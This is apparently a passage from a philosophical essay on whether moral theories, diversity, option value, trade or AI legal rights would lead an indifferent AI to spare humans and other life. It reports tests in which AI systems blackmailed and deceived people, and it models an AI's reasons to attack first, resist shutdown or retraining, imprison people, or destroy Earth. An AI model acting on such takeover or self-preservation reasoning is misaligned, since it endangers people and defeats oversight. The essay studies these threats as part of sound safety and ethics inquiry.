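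In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld looks back on more than thirty years of work on the argument and distinguishes two ways to generalise from Agnes. On the weaker reading, each agent must defend its own freedom and well-being. On the stronger one, each agent must treat every agent's freedom and well-being as a constraint on what it does. Gewirth needs the stronger reading, and Beyleveld thinks an agent is committed to it. If Agnes must hold that Brian ought to support her, she must hold that he ought to do so because she is an agent. Brian is an agent too, so she would have to accept that she ought to support him. That inference seems right, but a critic will deny that Agnes has to think Brian ought to support her.

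Beyleveld also has arguments for people who already accept that agents deserve impartial treatment. That premise makes it much easier to argue from Agnes's needs to Brian's rights, so these arguments might persuade an AI that developers had trained to be impartial. But the sand-counter doesn't accept the premise, and Gewirth set out to do without it.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote Gewirth's argument in a formal language and proved its conclusion with Isabelle, a program that checks every inference. To make the proof work, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated, about goodness, interference, and what obligations imply. Having these premises written out makes it easier to see where the difficulty lies.

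The disputed step seems to depend on the added premise about goodness, which says roughly that if an agent must regard something as good, and the thing is possible, then it ought to come about. The formal language always labels "good" with the agent who holds the thing to be good, but it doesn't label "ought" with an agent. So something that is good from Agnes's point of view becomes something that ought to be the case regardless of point of view, and this "ought" then applies to Brian. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof shows that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, but they don't set out to defend Gewirth's theory, and the sand-counter could reject the premise about goodness without giving up any of its plans.

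### What the principle would protect

If the argument succeeded, it would forbid an AI from replacing people with happier beings, because the rights belong to individual agents. The rights also cover food and shelter, so the AI couldn't let people starve. When rights conflict, those that an agent needs most in order to act come first, so a person's need to stay alive would outrank an AI's wish for more computers.

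The protection also extends to some of the natural world. Beyleveld points out that what an agent needs depends on its biology. Humans need air of a certain composition, and an agent with a different makeup might not. An AI that didn't breathe would still have to leave people their atmosphere, along with the soil and insects their crops depend on. It would also have to help people who couldn't meet their needs alone, if it could do so without a comparable sacrifice. A very powerful AI could feed everyone while sacrificing little, so the principle would require it to do much more than spare people.

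People could give up some of this protection. Beyleveld contrasts Gewirth's principle with Kant's humanity formula, which forbids agents to damage their own agency except to prevent at least as great a harm. Gewirth's principle allows such damage unless it would harm other agents disproportionately, so it would permit an AI to kill people who had freely agreed to die. Agreement obtained by lies or threats wouldn't count, but an AI might be able to persuade people to agree to a great deal without either.

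Hooker's version has an exception that a frightened AI might use. He thinks you can tie up a burglar who is wrecking your house without violating his autonomy, as long as he would do the same to you if you were wrecking his. An AI could say that people would certainly lock it up if they thought it dangerous, so it may lock up people it thinks dangerous. Hooker adds that such coercion may still be wrong for other reasons, and that murder is incompatible with every plan a person might have. These limits would probably stop the AI from killing people, but might not stop it from imprisoning many of them.

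### Which living things are agents?

These arguments would give most living things no rights of their own. Hooker counts a creature as an agent only if some of its behaviour can reasonably be explained by its reasons for acting. A person who holds their breath to cure hiccups has such a reason, but a mosquito that bites someone doesn't, because there is nothing to explain beyond its chemistry and biology. An oak tree is even further from agency. Kornai notes that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans make tools for later use, but thinks reflective reasoning is largely absent in animals other than apes and perhaps whales. Newborn babies can't reason reflectively either.

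Gewirth proposed that creatures have rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. Beyleveld now rejects this, because being nearly an agent doesn't give a creature part of a right that depends on being one. He and the legal scholar Shaun Pattinson argue from precaution instead. Agnes can't be certain that anyone else is an agent, because she can observe only that they behave like agents. If she treats a real agent as a thing, she violates its rights, which is usually a much worse mistake than treating a thing as an agent. She should therefore treat whatever behaves like an agent as one, and she also has some duties to creatures that don't appear to be agents, in case they are.

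*Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies*, an April 2026 conference paper, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that blackmailed and deceived people in tests. It recommends treating a possible agent as an agent unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent, and it gives human safety priority over an AI's survival. An AI that followed this rule would have a reason to be careful with whales, and perhaps a slight reason to be careful with beetles. But it might be surer of its own agency than of anyone else's, and could then put itself first whenever its survival was at stake.

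The AI could even doubt that humans are agents. Kornai worries about this because people have often denied the status of others, and he hopes that developers can build AIs that recognise humans as agents and value this ability. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof doesn't help, since it assumes that any agent counts as one from every point of view. Hooker has a better answer. He imagines owning a household robot whose program he knows well enough to predict everything it does. When it leaves the dishes unwashed, it explains that its joints are rusting and that a mechanic told it to avoid water. He can still regard the robot as an agent, because its reasons explain its behaviour as well as its circuits do. Likewise, an AI's ability to predict every human decision wouldn't show that humans never act for reasons.

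Korsgaard gives animals a more direct claim. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that people value their rational choices but also think it matters whether they are fed, safe and free from pain. These things are good for them because they are animals, not because they can reason. Someone who treats their own comfort as worth pursuing for this reason should admit that a whale's comfort matters too. The whale can't make or keep moral laws, but a rational being can recognise that its life goes well or badly for it. The argument doesn't cover plants, because nothing is good or bad from a plant's point of view.

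Korsgaard addresses her argument to animals that reason, and an advanced AI would not be one. If the AI couldn't feel hunger or pain, it would never have claimed that its own comfort mattered, so it would have no such claim to extend to whales. The sand-counter, which values counting sand, might have to concede at most that other beings' projects matter. An AI that could feel pleasure and pain would be closer to the reader Korsgaard has in mind. But the argument would work only if the AI also accepted that what is good for it is good from everyone's point of view, which is much the same step that critics reject in Gewirth's argument.

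### Why be an agent?

Philosophers call theories of this kind constitutivist, because they try to derive norms from what makes something count as an action or an agent. Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that such norms would have no authority by themselves. For example, somebody who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but this matters only if they have a reason to play chess and not some similar game. Similarly, even if agency does involve respecting others, a being could reply that it is content to be a "shmagent", which is just like an agent except that it lacks whatever commits agents to respect.

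Constitutivists often answer that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. Anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already acting as one by looking for a reason. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also finds the objection overrated, but argues that both sides have mistaken the source of the norm's authority. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nothing gives them a reason to be agents. Similarly, parents have reasons to look after their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents.

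These answers may be enough to defend constitutivism as a theory of where reasons come from, but they do less to protect anyone from a shmagent. A machine that never asks why it should be an agent avoids the contradiction involved in asking, and people can build a shmagent without justifying being one. Even a machine that understood the whole argument might not be moved by it, just as it might not be moved by a moral truth.

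Gewirth's argument begins from judgements that an agent makes about itself, so an AI that never makes them would fall outside the argument without rejecting any of it. For example, a program that compares millions of plans and carries out whichever would get the most sand counted may never judge that counting sand is good, or that it must be free to do so. If something carries out the steps without having voluntarily chosen a goal, Kornai describes it as an instrument and holds its maker responsible for what it does. He worries more about semi-autonomous machines than about fully autonomous ones. The programs that these arguments don't apply to might therefore be among the most dangerous.

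Hooker's theory has a similar limit. He thinks that unethical reasons are incoherent and so can't explain behaviour, which means that unethical behaviour isn't action. A truly autonomous machine would therefore never oppress humans, but only because of how he defines autonomy. An AI that killed everyone wouldn't count as autonomous. Hooker expects some machines to become "clever scoundrels" and wants safeguards against them.

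### Building the argument into an AI

Kornai wants to bind AIs to Gewirth's principle as firmly as mathematics binds them. No AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals, and Kornai hopes a formal proof of the principle would be just as inescapable for any AI able to follow it. But contradicting itself wouldn't stop an AI from killing people, whereas squaring the circle is impossible even for an AI that rejects the proof. Kornai acknowledges this problem and calls the pain of contradiction "relatively mild", since people often eat cheesecake even when they know they shouldn't.

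He answers that AIs that respect the principle might outcompete those that don't, and could then restrain them. He thinks this would follow if someone could prove that no system of logic can outperform its rivals unless it also yields the principle. He doesn't have such a proof and calls these remarks speculative. It is also hard to see why a mistake about rights would make an AI worse at technical tasks such as building rockets.

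Others have tried to get machines to reason correctly about ethics. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote Kant's supreme moral principle in a logic of obligation, put it into a theorem prover, and tested whether the results matched what Kantian ethics should imply. A system like this might be able to show that an AI's plan is wrong, but the AI would also need to be built to drop the plan.

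Kornai and colleagues treat this as an unsolved engineering problem. They expect an AI to have drives to maximise various quantities and a separate part that makes deductions, and they don't claim to know how to make the deductions override the drives. They propose testing different designs on AIs that can act only by proving theorems, and so can't manufacture paperclips. Much of this was still a research plan in 2023. If one of the designs worked, the AI would respect people because its developers had given moral reasoning control over its drives. An AI without that control could prove theorems just as well and still follow a drive to count sand.

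## Diversity, information and the value of not acting irreversibly

As far as anyone knows, an oak tree doesn't feel pain or act for reasons, so concern for welfare and respect for rational agents protect it only for the sake of the animals or agents that depend on it. Yet many people think that destroying the world's last oak would be bad even if no creature missed it. The UN's Convention on Biological Diversity begins by affirming that diversity has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified it, as Baum and Owe note in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2024). An AI that accepted some version of this idea would have grounds to spare the many living things that can't suffer or reason.

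### A good of its own

The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own. A tree grows, repairs damage and reproduces, so its life can go well or badly even if it feels nothing. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel explain in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that sunlight and water are good for a plant in this sense, and being eaten by an animal is bad for it. Taylor's view, which philosophers call biocentrism, was that we should respect each organism's good for its own sake and that no species is worth more than another.

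Taylor's duties are owed to individual organisms, so an AI that accepted them couldn't justify felling one oak by planting two. They also cover beetles and microbes, though this may be too generous. A human body contains tens of trillions of bacteria, and a course of antibiotics would count as mass killing. One of Taylor's rules for such conflicts lets moral agents destroy organisms that threaten them if they have no other way to protect themselves. An AI that expected people to switch it off might claim the same permission.

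Taylor wrote about living organisms, but the features he relied on need not be biological. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that growth has a direction, so anything that grows, potentially including software, can thrive or fail to thrive. Computer viruses already use a computer's resources to copy themselves with variations. If biocentrism depends on how a thing is organised, it is therefore substrate-neutral and gives an AI no reason to prefer oaks to artificial organisms.

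It is hard to get from "sunlight is good for the oak" to "I have a reason to leave the oak its sunlight". Oil is good for an engine, but nobody thinks that engines have a moral claim to it. A biocentrist can answer that an engine's purposes come from the people who built it, while an oak's purposes are its own. But this answer is awkward to give an AI, because it suggests that the AI's purposes, which also come from the people who built it, are not its own either.

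Witkowski and Schwitzgebel use another example to illustrate the value of simple life. Few people worry about the bacteria that antibiotics kill, but if explorers found microbes on another planet, people would not destroy them so casually. This is partly because the microbes would be scientifically useful, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it is also reasonable to value them for their own sake. They add that the first alien microbes we find might be artificial, left behind by an earlier civilisation. Being artificial wouldn't make them less worth keeping. But if they are precious because they are unique and complex, artificial life made by an AI could be precious for the same reasons.

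### Existence as information

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that being, understood as information, is more fundamental than life and pain, and that every "information entity" has a minimal moral claim. *Metaphysical Foundations for Information Ethics* lists humans, other animals, plants, non-living artefacts and objects in cyberspace among these entities. For Floridi, the basic evil is entropy, by which he means the destruction or corruption of such entities, not the quantity that physicists measure. According to Brey (2008), he holds that agents have duties not to cause entropy, to prevent and remove it, and to help informational entities flourish.

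Floridi's theory is about as substrate-neutral as a theory can be, and it covers an AI made of information. But it also gives paperclips a minimal claim to exist, so an AI that turned a forest into paperclips would be destroying some information entities and creating others. To show that this was wrong, Floridi has to say that the forest is richer than the paperclips, and he can't measure richness simply by how much information it takes to describe a thing. A full description of a cloud of gas, with the position of every molecule, would be longer than a description of the same molecules arranged in a crystal, but nobody thinks this makes the gas more valuable.

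Even if there were a good measure of richness and a forest scored highly on it, an AI could design an artificial system that used the same matter and scored higher. The duty not to destroy would count against replacing the forest, and the duty to promote flourishing would count in favour. A theory that gives every entity only a minimal claim seems unlikely to stop an AI from replacing the forest with something much richer.

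### The value of variety

Baum and Owe ask whether diversity itself has intrinsic value. Diversity is a property of groups, and they start from a definition with three parts. Variety is the number of categories in a group, balance is how evenly its members are spread among them, and disparity is how different the categories are. A rodent and a frog are therefore more diverse than a rodent and a marsupial, which are both mammals. A planet covered in paperclips would rate poorly on all three because it would have only one category.

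To test whether people value diversity for itself, Baum and Owe imagine that the universe is about to end and only one capsule will survive. Humanity can fill it with three cups, or with a cup, a ball and a shoe. Baum and Owe would choose the mixture, although nobody will ever see it. That preference might depend on the objects being the last relics of civilisation, so they replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which have never existed and are known only to differ from each other. They still prefer one of each, and would hope for that result even if chance decided. They conclude that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases.

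Schwitzgebel reaches a similar view in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) by imagining a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody here will ever see. He hopes that it isn't a sterile rock, that it has more than microbes, and that some of its creatures tell jokes and disagree about ethics. He admits that he hasn't argued for this view, and that he has no argument against someone who would prefer the rock, as the sand-counting AI presumably would if the rock had sand.

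Valuing diversity protects what already exists better than valuing total welfare does. Baum and Owe think each extra cup in the capsule adds less value than the one before. Suppose the same holds for worlds, and the nth world of a given kind adds 1/n points. If an AI had already built a billion similar artificial worlds, another would add about a billionth of a point, while the only living planet would add a whole point. The AI might be able to turn Earth into something equally novel, but it could do that with another planet and keep Earth too.

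An AI could keep most of life's variety without keeping all of Earth, though, by preserving a few breeding pairs of each species. An AI that wanted as much diversity as possible might also find Earth repetitive. Biologists have named about 400,000 species of beetle, and most are much more like one another than like anything the AI could invent. Baum and Owe consider a box that maximises the diversity of whatever goes into it, and find that they have conflicting intuitions about whether to use it. They also discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that losing a few species from a world with many takes away only a little diversity. By the same reasoning, losing all of Earth's life might be a small loss in a universe with trillions of kinds of artificial organism.

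Baum and Owe conclude that diversity may be a weak value compared with others. Even a weak value could be enough for a powerful AI to spare Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so. But the AI would have to hold that value, and philosophers have done little to show why anyone must. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh survey theories of intrinsic value in natural and artificial things in *Nonhuman Value* and find that philosophers have not explored diversity enough.

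None of these theories favours Earth's life over an artificial system that is just as rich and unusual. To prefer Earth's life, an AI would have to value Earth's history. Baum and Owe discuss one of Napoleon's hats, which sold at auction for $1.4 million. A perfect replica would be worth far less, because Napoleon never wore it. Similarly, a replica of a coral reef would lack the billions of years of evolution that produced the original. Valuing history would protect the actual reef from being replaced. It is also substrate-neutral, since a silicon ecosystem with an equally long history would merit the same protection. However, caring about originals may be a human peculiarity, and an AI could know an object's full history without valuing the object more for it.

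### Earth as a source of information

An AI that cared about none of this might still find life on Earth useful. Chakrabarti suggests that humanity, as an example of an evolved intelligent species, would help an AI understand any others it met. Turchin thinks an advanced AI would want to simulate human history to help it estimate how often civilisations like ours arise and what kinds of AI they build, and so what it might encounter in space. He adds that Earth may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe, and that the AI should keep all the information because nobody knows which parts will turn out to be critical.

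This could appeal to an AI with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach has no interest in evolution, but it would want to know whether aliens might take the beach.

It is much less clear that the AI would need the living planet. Turchin himself estimates that several milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes of data about humans, and that a small group of people could live on a space base of several thousand tonnes. Earth is about 10³⁰ times as heavy as that computing material and 10¹⁸ times as heavy as the base. If there are ten million species and each genome takes up a gigabyte, one genome from every species would fit into ten petabytes, a hundredth of an exabyte.

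A scan captures only what somebody thought to measure. Victorian collectors kept birds' eggs because they were pretty and rare. In the 1960s, scientists measured old and new eggshells and found that the shells had become thinner after farmers started using the pesticide DDT. Drawings of the eggs would not have shown this. So an AI that doesn't know what it will later want to study should prefer real specimens to a description. But the old eggs had been in storage for decades, so this example supports keeping museum specimens, not necessarily living organisms.

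Unlike a museum, a living planet also produces new information. Chakrabarti suggests that human thinking may be different from the AI's and complementary to it, and that a few people among billions have ideas nobody could have predicted, while the others maintain the civilisation that makes this possible. But he also tells the AI that it learned from human culture and that its mind may be continuous with ours. The more that is true, the less people can teach it. An AI that wanted unfamiliar ideas could probably get stranger ones by building new minds than by relying on people. If it wanted only the rare human geniuses, it might try to breed them.

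### Would a curious AI find humans interesting?

Some people expect that curiosity will lead an AI to value humans. When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has long predicted that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins, at least until they fully understand them.

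In Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, an agent gets a reward when it discovers a pattern that lets it describe its observations more briefly. The agent is bored by random noise, which has no patterns to discover, and by things it already understands, which have no new ones. Humans would therefore interest such an AI only while it was still learning from them. For a superintelligence, that might last a week, or it might last a long time because human culture keeps changing.

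Curiosity would give an AI a reason to preserve humans only if they were more interesting than whatever else it could do with the same resources, not just more interesting than bare rock. Those alternatives might include simulating a thousand alien civilisations. Curiosity is therefore open to the same objection as total welfare, because something else may always offer more of what the AI is looking for.

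Curiosity about a creature is also different from kindness towards it. Entomologists who love beetles still kill and pin them. Terrible events can be interesting to study, as the Black Death is to historians, and an AI fascinated by people might want to know how they behave in a famine, or how a city of children would govern itself. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who imagined AIs keeping humans as livestock that produced information. Human researchers have ethics committees because curiosity alone doesn't make them treat their subjects well, and a curious AI would need something that served the same purpose.

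Curiosity might at least protect wild animals from too much interference, because an observer who wants to know how whales live naturally has to leave them alone. An AI could study humans in the same way, but it would learn different things by experimenting on them, and it would probably want to do both.

### Killing can wait

The letters to future AIs also contain an argument that doesn't depend on any known use for life. An AI that spares humanity keeps the option of destroying it later, whereas destroying it may be irreversible. Chakrabarti extends this argument to the whole biosphere, and points out that an AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the same reasoning in 1974 to show why a government unsure of the value of wild land should be slower to develop it.

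To illustrate the argument, suppose an AI can either use Earth's matter now or do research first and then decide. Using the matter now would produce 1 unit of whatever the AI wants in the first period and 10 units in the second. There is a 10 per cent chance that a living Earth will have a use worth 100 units in the second period; otherwise it is worth nothing. The research will show which is true.

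If the AI destroys Earth's life now, it gets 1 + 10 = 11 units. If it commits itself to keeping Earth for good, it can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. An AI that had to decide once and for all should therefore destroy it. But if it waits, it can keep Earth if it proves useful and use the matter if it doesn't. It can then expect

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 units,

which is better than either.

More generally, let *a* be what the AI gains by using Earth during the waiting period, *b* what it gains by using Earth afterwards, *V* the possible value of a living Earth, and *p* the probability that Earth has that value. If *V* is greater than *b*, waiting is better than destroying Earth now when

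p × (V − b) > a.

In the example, this means that *p* has to be above about 1.1 per cent. The results for different probabilities are as follows.

| Chance that Earth proves useful | Destroy now | Keep for good | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| 100% | 11 | 100 | 100 |

When the chance is 0 or 100 per cent, the AI has nothing to learn, so being able to decide later has no value. An AI that is certain Earth is useless loses a unit by waiting and gains nothing.

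Waiting is worthwhile because the AI expects to learn the answer, not just because it is uncertain. If the chance is 10 per cent but the research will never settle the question, the AI will face the same choice in the second period and can expect 10 units whichever way it decides. It should therefore take the 11 units now.

### How long would the uncertainty last?

One reader of these letters replied in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. The AI would probably keep humans in some form at first, since that would take few resources and it might have overlooked a use for them. But working out the best strategy would be its top priority, and eventually it would think of everything. People could not count on its uncertainty to save them for long, unless there was a more concrete reason why keeping them would lead to more squiggles.

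The best objection to relying on this argument is that an AI that learns quickly has a good reason to wait before acting irreversibly, but won't have to wait long. Turchin advises the AI to put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. That could take forever, but the AI could stop waiting as soon as it had answered the questions that affect the value of Earth.

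Some of those questions can't be answered by thinking harder. A superintelligence might quickly understand human biology, but it couldn't learn what is happening a billion light years away until light from there arrived. If the value of a living Earth depends on who else exists and what they want, an AI could remain uncertain for a very long time. It would also gain very little by using Earth once it had many stars, so even a very small *p* could justify waiting. But this works only if the AI has some reason to think that distant strangers would make Earth valuable to it, and that reason has to come from outside the option-value argument.

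### Is waiting the safe choice?

Turchin argues that an AI that spares humanity keeps all its options, while one that kills everyone loses half of them. He offers this asymmetry in reply to the common objection that arguments from remote possibilities cancel out, since humans might prove useful but might also rebel.

The example partly supports him. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a living Earth would do 100 units of damage in the second period. If the AI committed itself to keeping Earth, the possible benefit and damage would cancel out, leaving an expected value of zero. But if it waited and found that Earth was dangerous, it could destroy Earth before the damage happened and still get 10 units. The expected value of waiting is 19 units, the same as before.

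The reply fails if the damage could happen before the AI finds out. Waiting gives the AI 8 units more than destroying Earth now. If its whole future is worth a million units, and people might switch it off permanently while it waits, then a risk of more than eight in a million outweighs that advantage. Waiting therefore also exposes the AI to an irreversible loss. Turchin claims that the AI could make the danger from humans as small as it liked, which is plausible for an AI that already controls the planet but much less so for one hiding in a data centre.

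The argument is weaker still if the AI can kill everyone and bring them back later, as the letters suggest. In the example, suppose the AI stores a complete record, uses Earth's matter now, and can restore the planet in the second period for 20 units. It can then expect 18 units, slightly less than if it waits. If restoring Earth takes only 5 units, it can expect 19.5, and does better by killing everyone now. Chakrabarti warns that revived people would be less inclined to trust the AI, but that would matter only if it needed their trust.

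The AI therefore has a reason to preserve its ability to have a living Earth, but not necessarily the creatures who live there now, and it has no reason to make their lives good. Turchin tries to cover their welfare by arguing that unbearable suffering is also irreversible, because nobody can change the past. But that is true of everything that has happened. What matters to the sand-counter is whether an act removes a choice that it might later want, and a whale's suffering doesn't remove any. An AI that kept whales and people only in case they proved useful could let them be miserable for as long as it took to decide.

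## Trade, contracts and reputation between unequal agents

An AI that kept people alive in case they became useful later might find that some are useful already. People can repair machines, sell land and keep promises, and an AI could pay for these things instead of taking them. Some philosophers think morality is a bargain of this kind, in which each side restrains itself because it gains from the other's restraint.

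### Morality as mutual advantage

Philosophers call this theory contractarianism. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that without a government, people would attack others for fear of being attacked first, and nobody could farm or build in safety. Everyone does better by giving up the freedom to attack and setting up a power that punishes anyone who breaks the agreement. This works even if nobody cares about anyone else, since the AI that wants only to count sand would also count more of it if nobody attacked.

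Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in power. He thought that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help, so nobody is safe without an agreement. He also concluded that a being whose power nobody could resist, by which he meant God, may rule without anyone's agreement. In 1751, David Hume imagined a case closer to an AI's position, in which people live among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them. Hume thought that people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could own nothing.

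David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that even a selfish agent should become one that keeps its bargains. Others can partly tell who is likely to cheat, and they offer their best bargains to those who aren't. An agent that keeps its word even when cheating would benefit it therefore gets more offers. But it benefits only from the offers of those whose cooperation it wants. Gauthier accepted that animals fall outside a morality of this kind, and people would also fall outside it for an AI that wanted nothing from them.

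### Comparative advantage

Economists argue that even the weakest party has something to offer. Suppose an AI needs batteries and clean solar panels, and its machines are better than people at providing both.

| | Batteries made in an hour | Or panels cleaned in an hour | Batteries given up per panel cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the AI's machines | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

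The machine gives up ten batteries for each panel it cleans, while the person gives up only a fifth of a battery, so the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning panels despite being slower at it. Suppose the AI gives the person two batteries for each panel they clean. In two hours the person cleans ten panels and gets 20 batteries, instead of the two they could have made. This frees the machine for an hour, in which it can make 100 batteries, so the AI gains 80 after giving the person 20. Both sides can gain however much better the AI is at everything, as long as the figures in the last column differ.

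This compares trading with a person to leaving them alone, but the AI could also compare trading to taking the person's land. Suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive could run one more machine, which would make 200 batteries in those two hours. Without the person, the AI would have to clean the ten panels itself and make 100 fewer batteries. It would still gain 100 batteries by taking the land, even if the person had been working for free.

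Trade protects people only while their work is worth more to an AI than what it could make from the resources they live on. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that human work could stay valuable for much longer than people expect. They describe a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Since that half hour is worth $500 to her, she is better off paying an accountant, Betty, $300 to do it. Alice couldn't gain working hours by taking Betty's lunch, but an AI could use Betty's share of the world's energy to run more copies of itself and do more work.

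Salib and Goldstein recognise this difference. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of energy, human workers use up the energy it needs, and it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live, and it could pay them in energy and vaccine formulas. Salib and Goldstein argue this arrangement could last however intelligent the AI became.

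That seems too hopeful for an AI that can build factories. It could relieve a shortage of chips with more factories, power and raw materials, and people live on top of some of these resources. But factories take time to build, so people might be worth hiring for some years. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people might remain better at some delicate manual tasks, or that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs. The second suggestion, which they call speculative, would protect people for longer, because a better machine couldn't take over a job that the AI wanted a human to do.

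None of this helps creatures that can't work for an AI. Whales have no services to sell, except perhaps to tourists.

### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein's main claim is that people would be safer if the law let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue. At present an AI is its owner's property. Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company would want to delete the first AI, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, which would give people a reason to attack even sooner.

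Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs ranked in the same order lead to the same result.

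Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to delete it. A mutual promise not to attack wouldn't help much either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving the AI only a right not to be switched off would do better. That right would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it later.

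However, courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make a similar trade. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, so both do better by continuing to trade.

This calculation ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but with steep enough discounting, no number of trades would do. Suppose each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, because relations might break down in between. All the trades together are then worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That allows for about a 20 per cent chance of a breakdown each year if the two sides trade daily, but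 only a 0.06 per cent chance if they trade once a year.

A bigger problem is that the attacker in the model gets 5,000 once and then the game ends. An AI that had defeated humanity would presumably keep using what it took. If it could make more than 3 units a round from people's land and power stations, a longer future would make attacking more attractive. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once human labour is of no use to an AI, so the legal argument depends on the same comparison as the solar panel example.

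Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on how powerful the AI is. People can reliably control a low-power system, such as GPT-4, whatever it wants. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from us. The argument is about the wide range in between, where an AI has roughly human abilities and could attack but might lose. To keep AIs in that range, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret.

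An AI that expected to become much stronger than people could trade peacefully until then and use force afterwards. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack it while they still could, so the peace might end before any AI became dominant.

Even when peace is worth more than a successful attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Let *V* be what the AI would gain from lasting peace, and *c* the probability that people will keep it. Using Salib and Goldstein's other payoffs, the AI should hold back if

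V × c > 5,000 × c + 1,000 × (1 − c),

which means that *c* must be greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000). If *V* is 6,000, the AI has to think people are more likely than not to keep the peace. If *V* is 10,000, a chance of just over one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help here by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

There is also evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group could harm the other, so we can learn little from this evidence about an AI that people couldn't harm.

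Property might protect people longer than wages would. A family whose labour was worthless could still grow food on its own land or rent the land out, as long as somebody could make the AI respect the family's ownership. People who owned nothing would depend on charity. Whales own nothing either, and would need people to protect the sea for them.

### Cooperation without a court

People often keep bargains that no court would enforce because they expect to deal with each other again. Game theorists label the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma *T* for cheating a partner who cooperates, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual cheating and *S* for cooperating with a cheat, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. If δ is how much an agent values the next round compared with this one, cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 −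 δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Salib and Goldstein give an example of a sale without an enforceable contract. The buyer gets 5 by taking the goods without paying, 3 from an honest sale, and 1 from no sale. Cooperation then requires a discount factor δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the buyer and seller discount the future only because they might never meet again, they can cooperate as long as the chance of meeting again is at least 50%.

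In this formula, *P* is what the cheat gets after the victim stops cooperating. An AI may get more than *P* if the victim can't retaliate. If it can seize people's resources and get as much from them every round as it got by cooperating, its payoff after cheating is *R*. The right-hand side is then 1, so an agent that discounts the future at all will cheat. If the payoff is higher than *R*, even a perfectly patient agent will cheat. The formula also assumes that the victim survives to play the next round, finds out about the cheating, and doesn't know which round will be the last, but these assumptions would be irrelevant if the AI killed everyone at once.

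A third party that saw what the AI had done could still retaliate on the victim's behalf by refusing to deal with the AI. The AI would then have something to lose again.

### Other AIs as witnesses

Chakrabarti suggests that an AI should want property rights to survive unless it is certain it will always be dominant, since it may one day need them itself. Respecting people's property would show future partners that they could trust it. This could be worth doing even if the effect on its reputation were small. Suppose sparing Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and a good reputation is worth a hundredth of them. The AI should then spare Earth if doing so raises its chance of earning that reputation by more than one in ten million.

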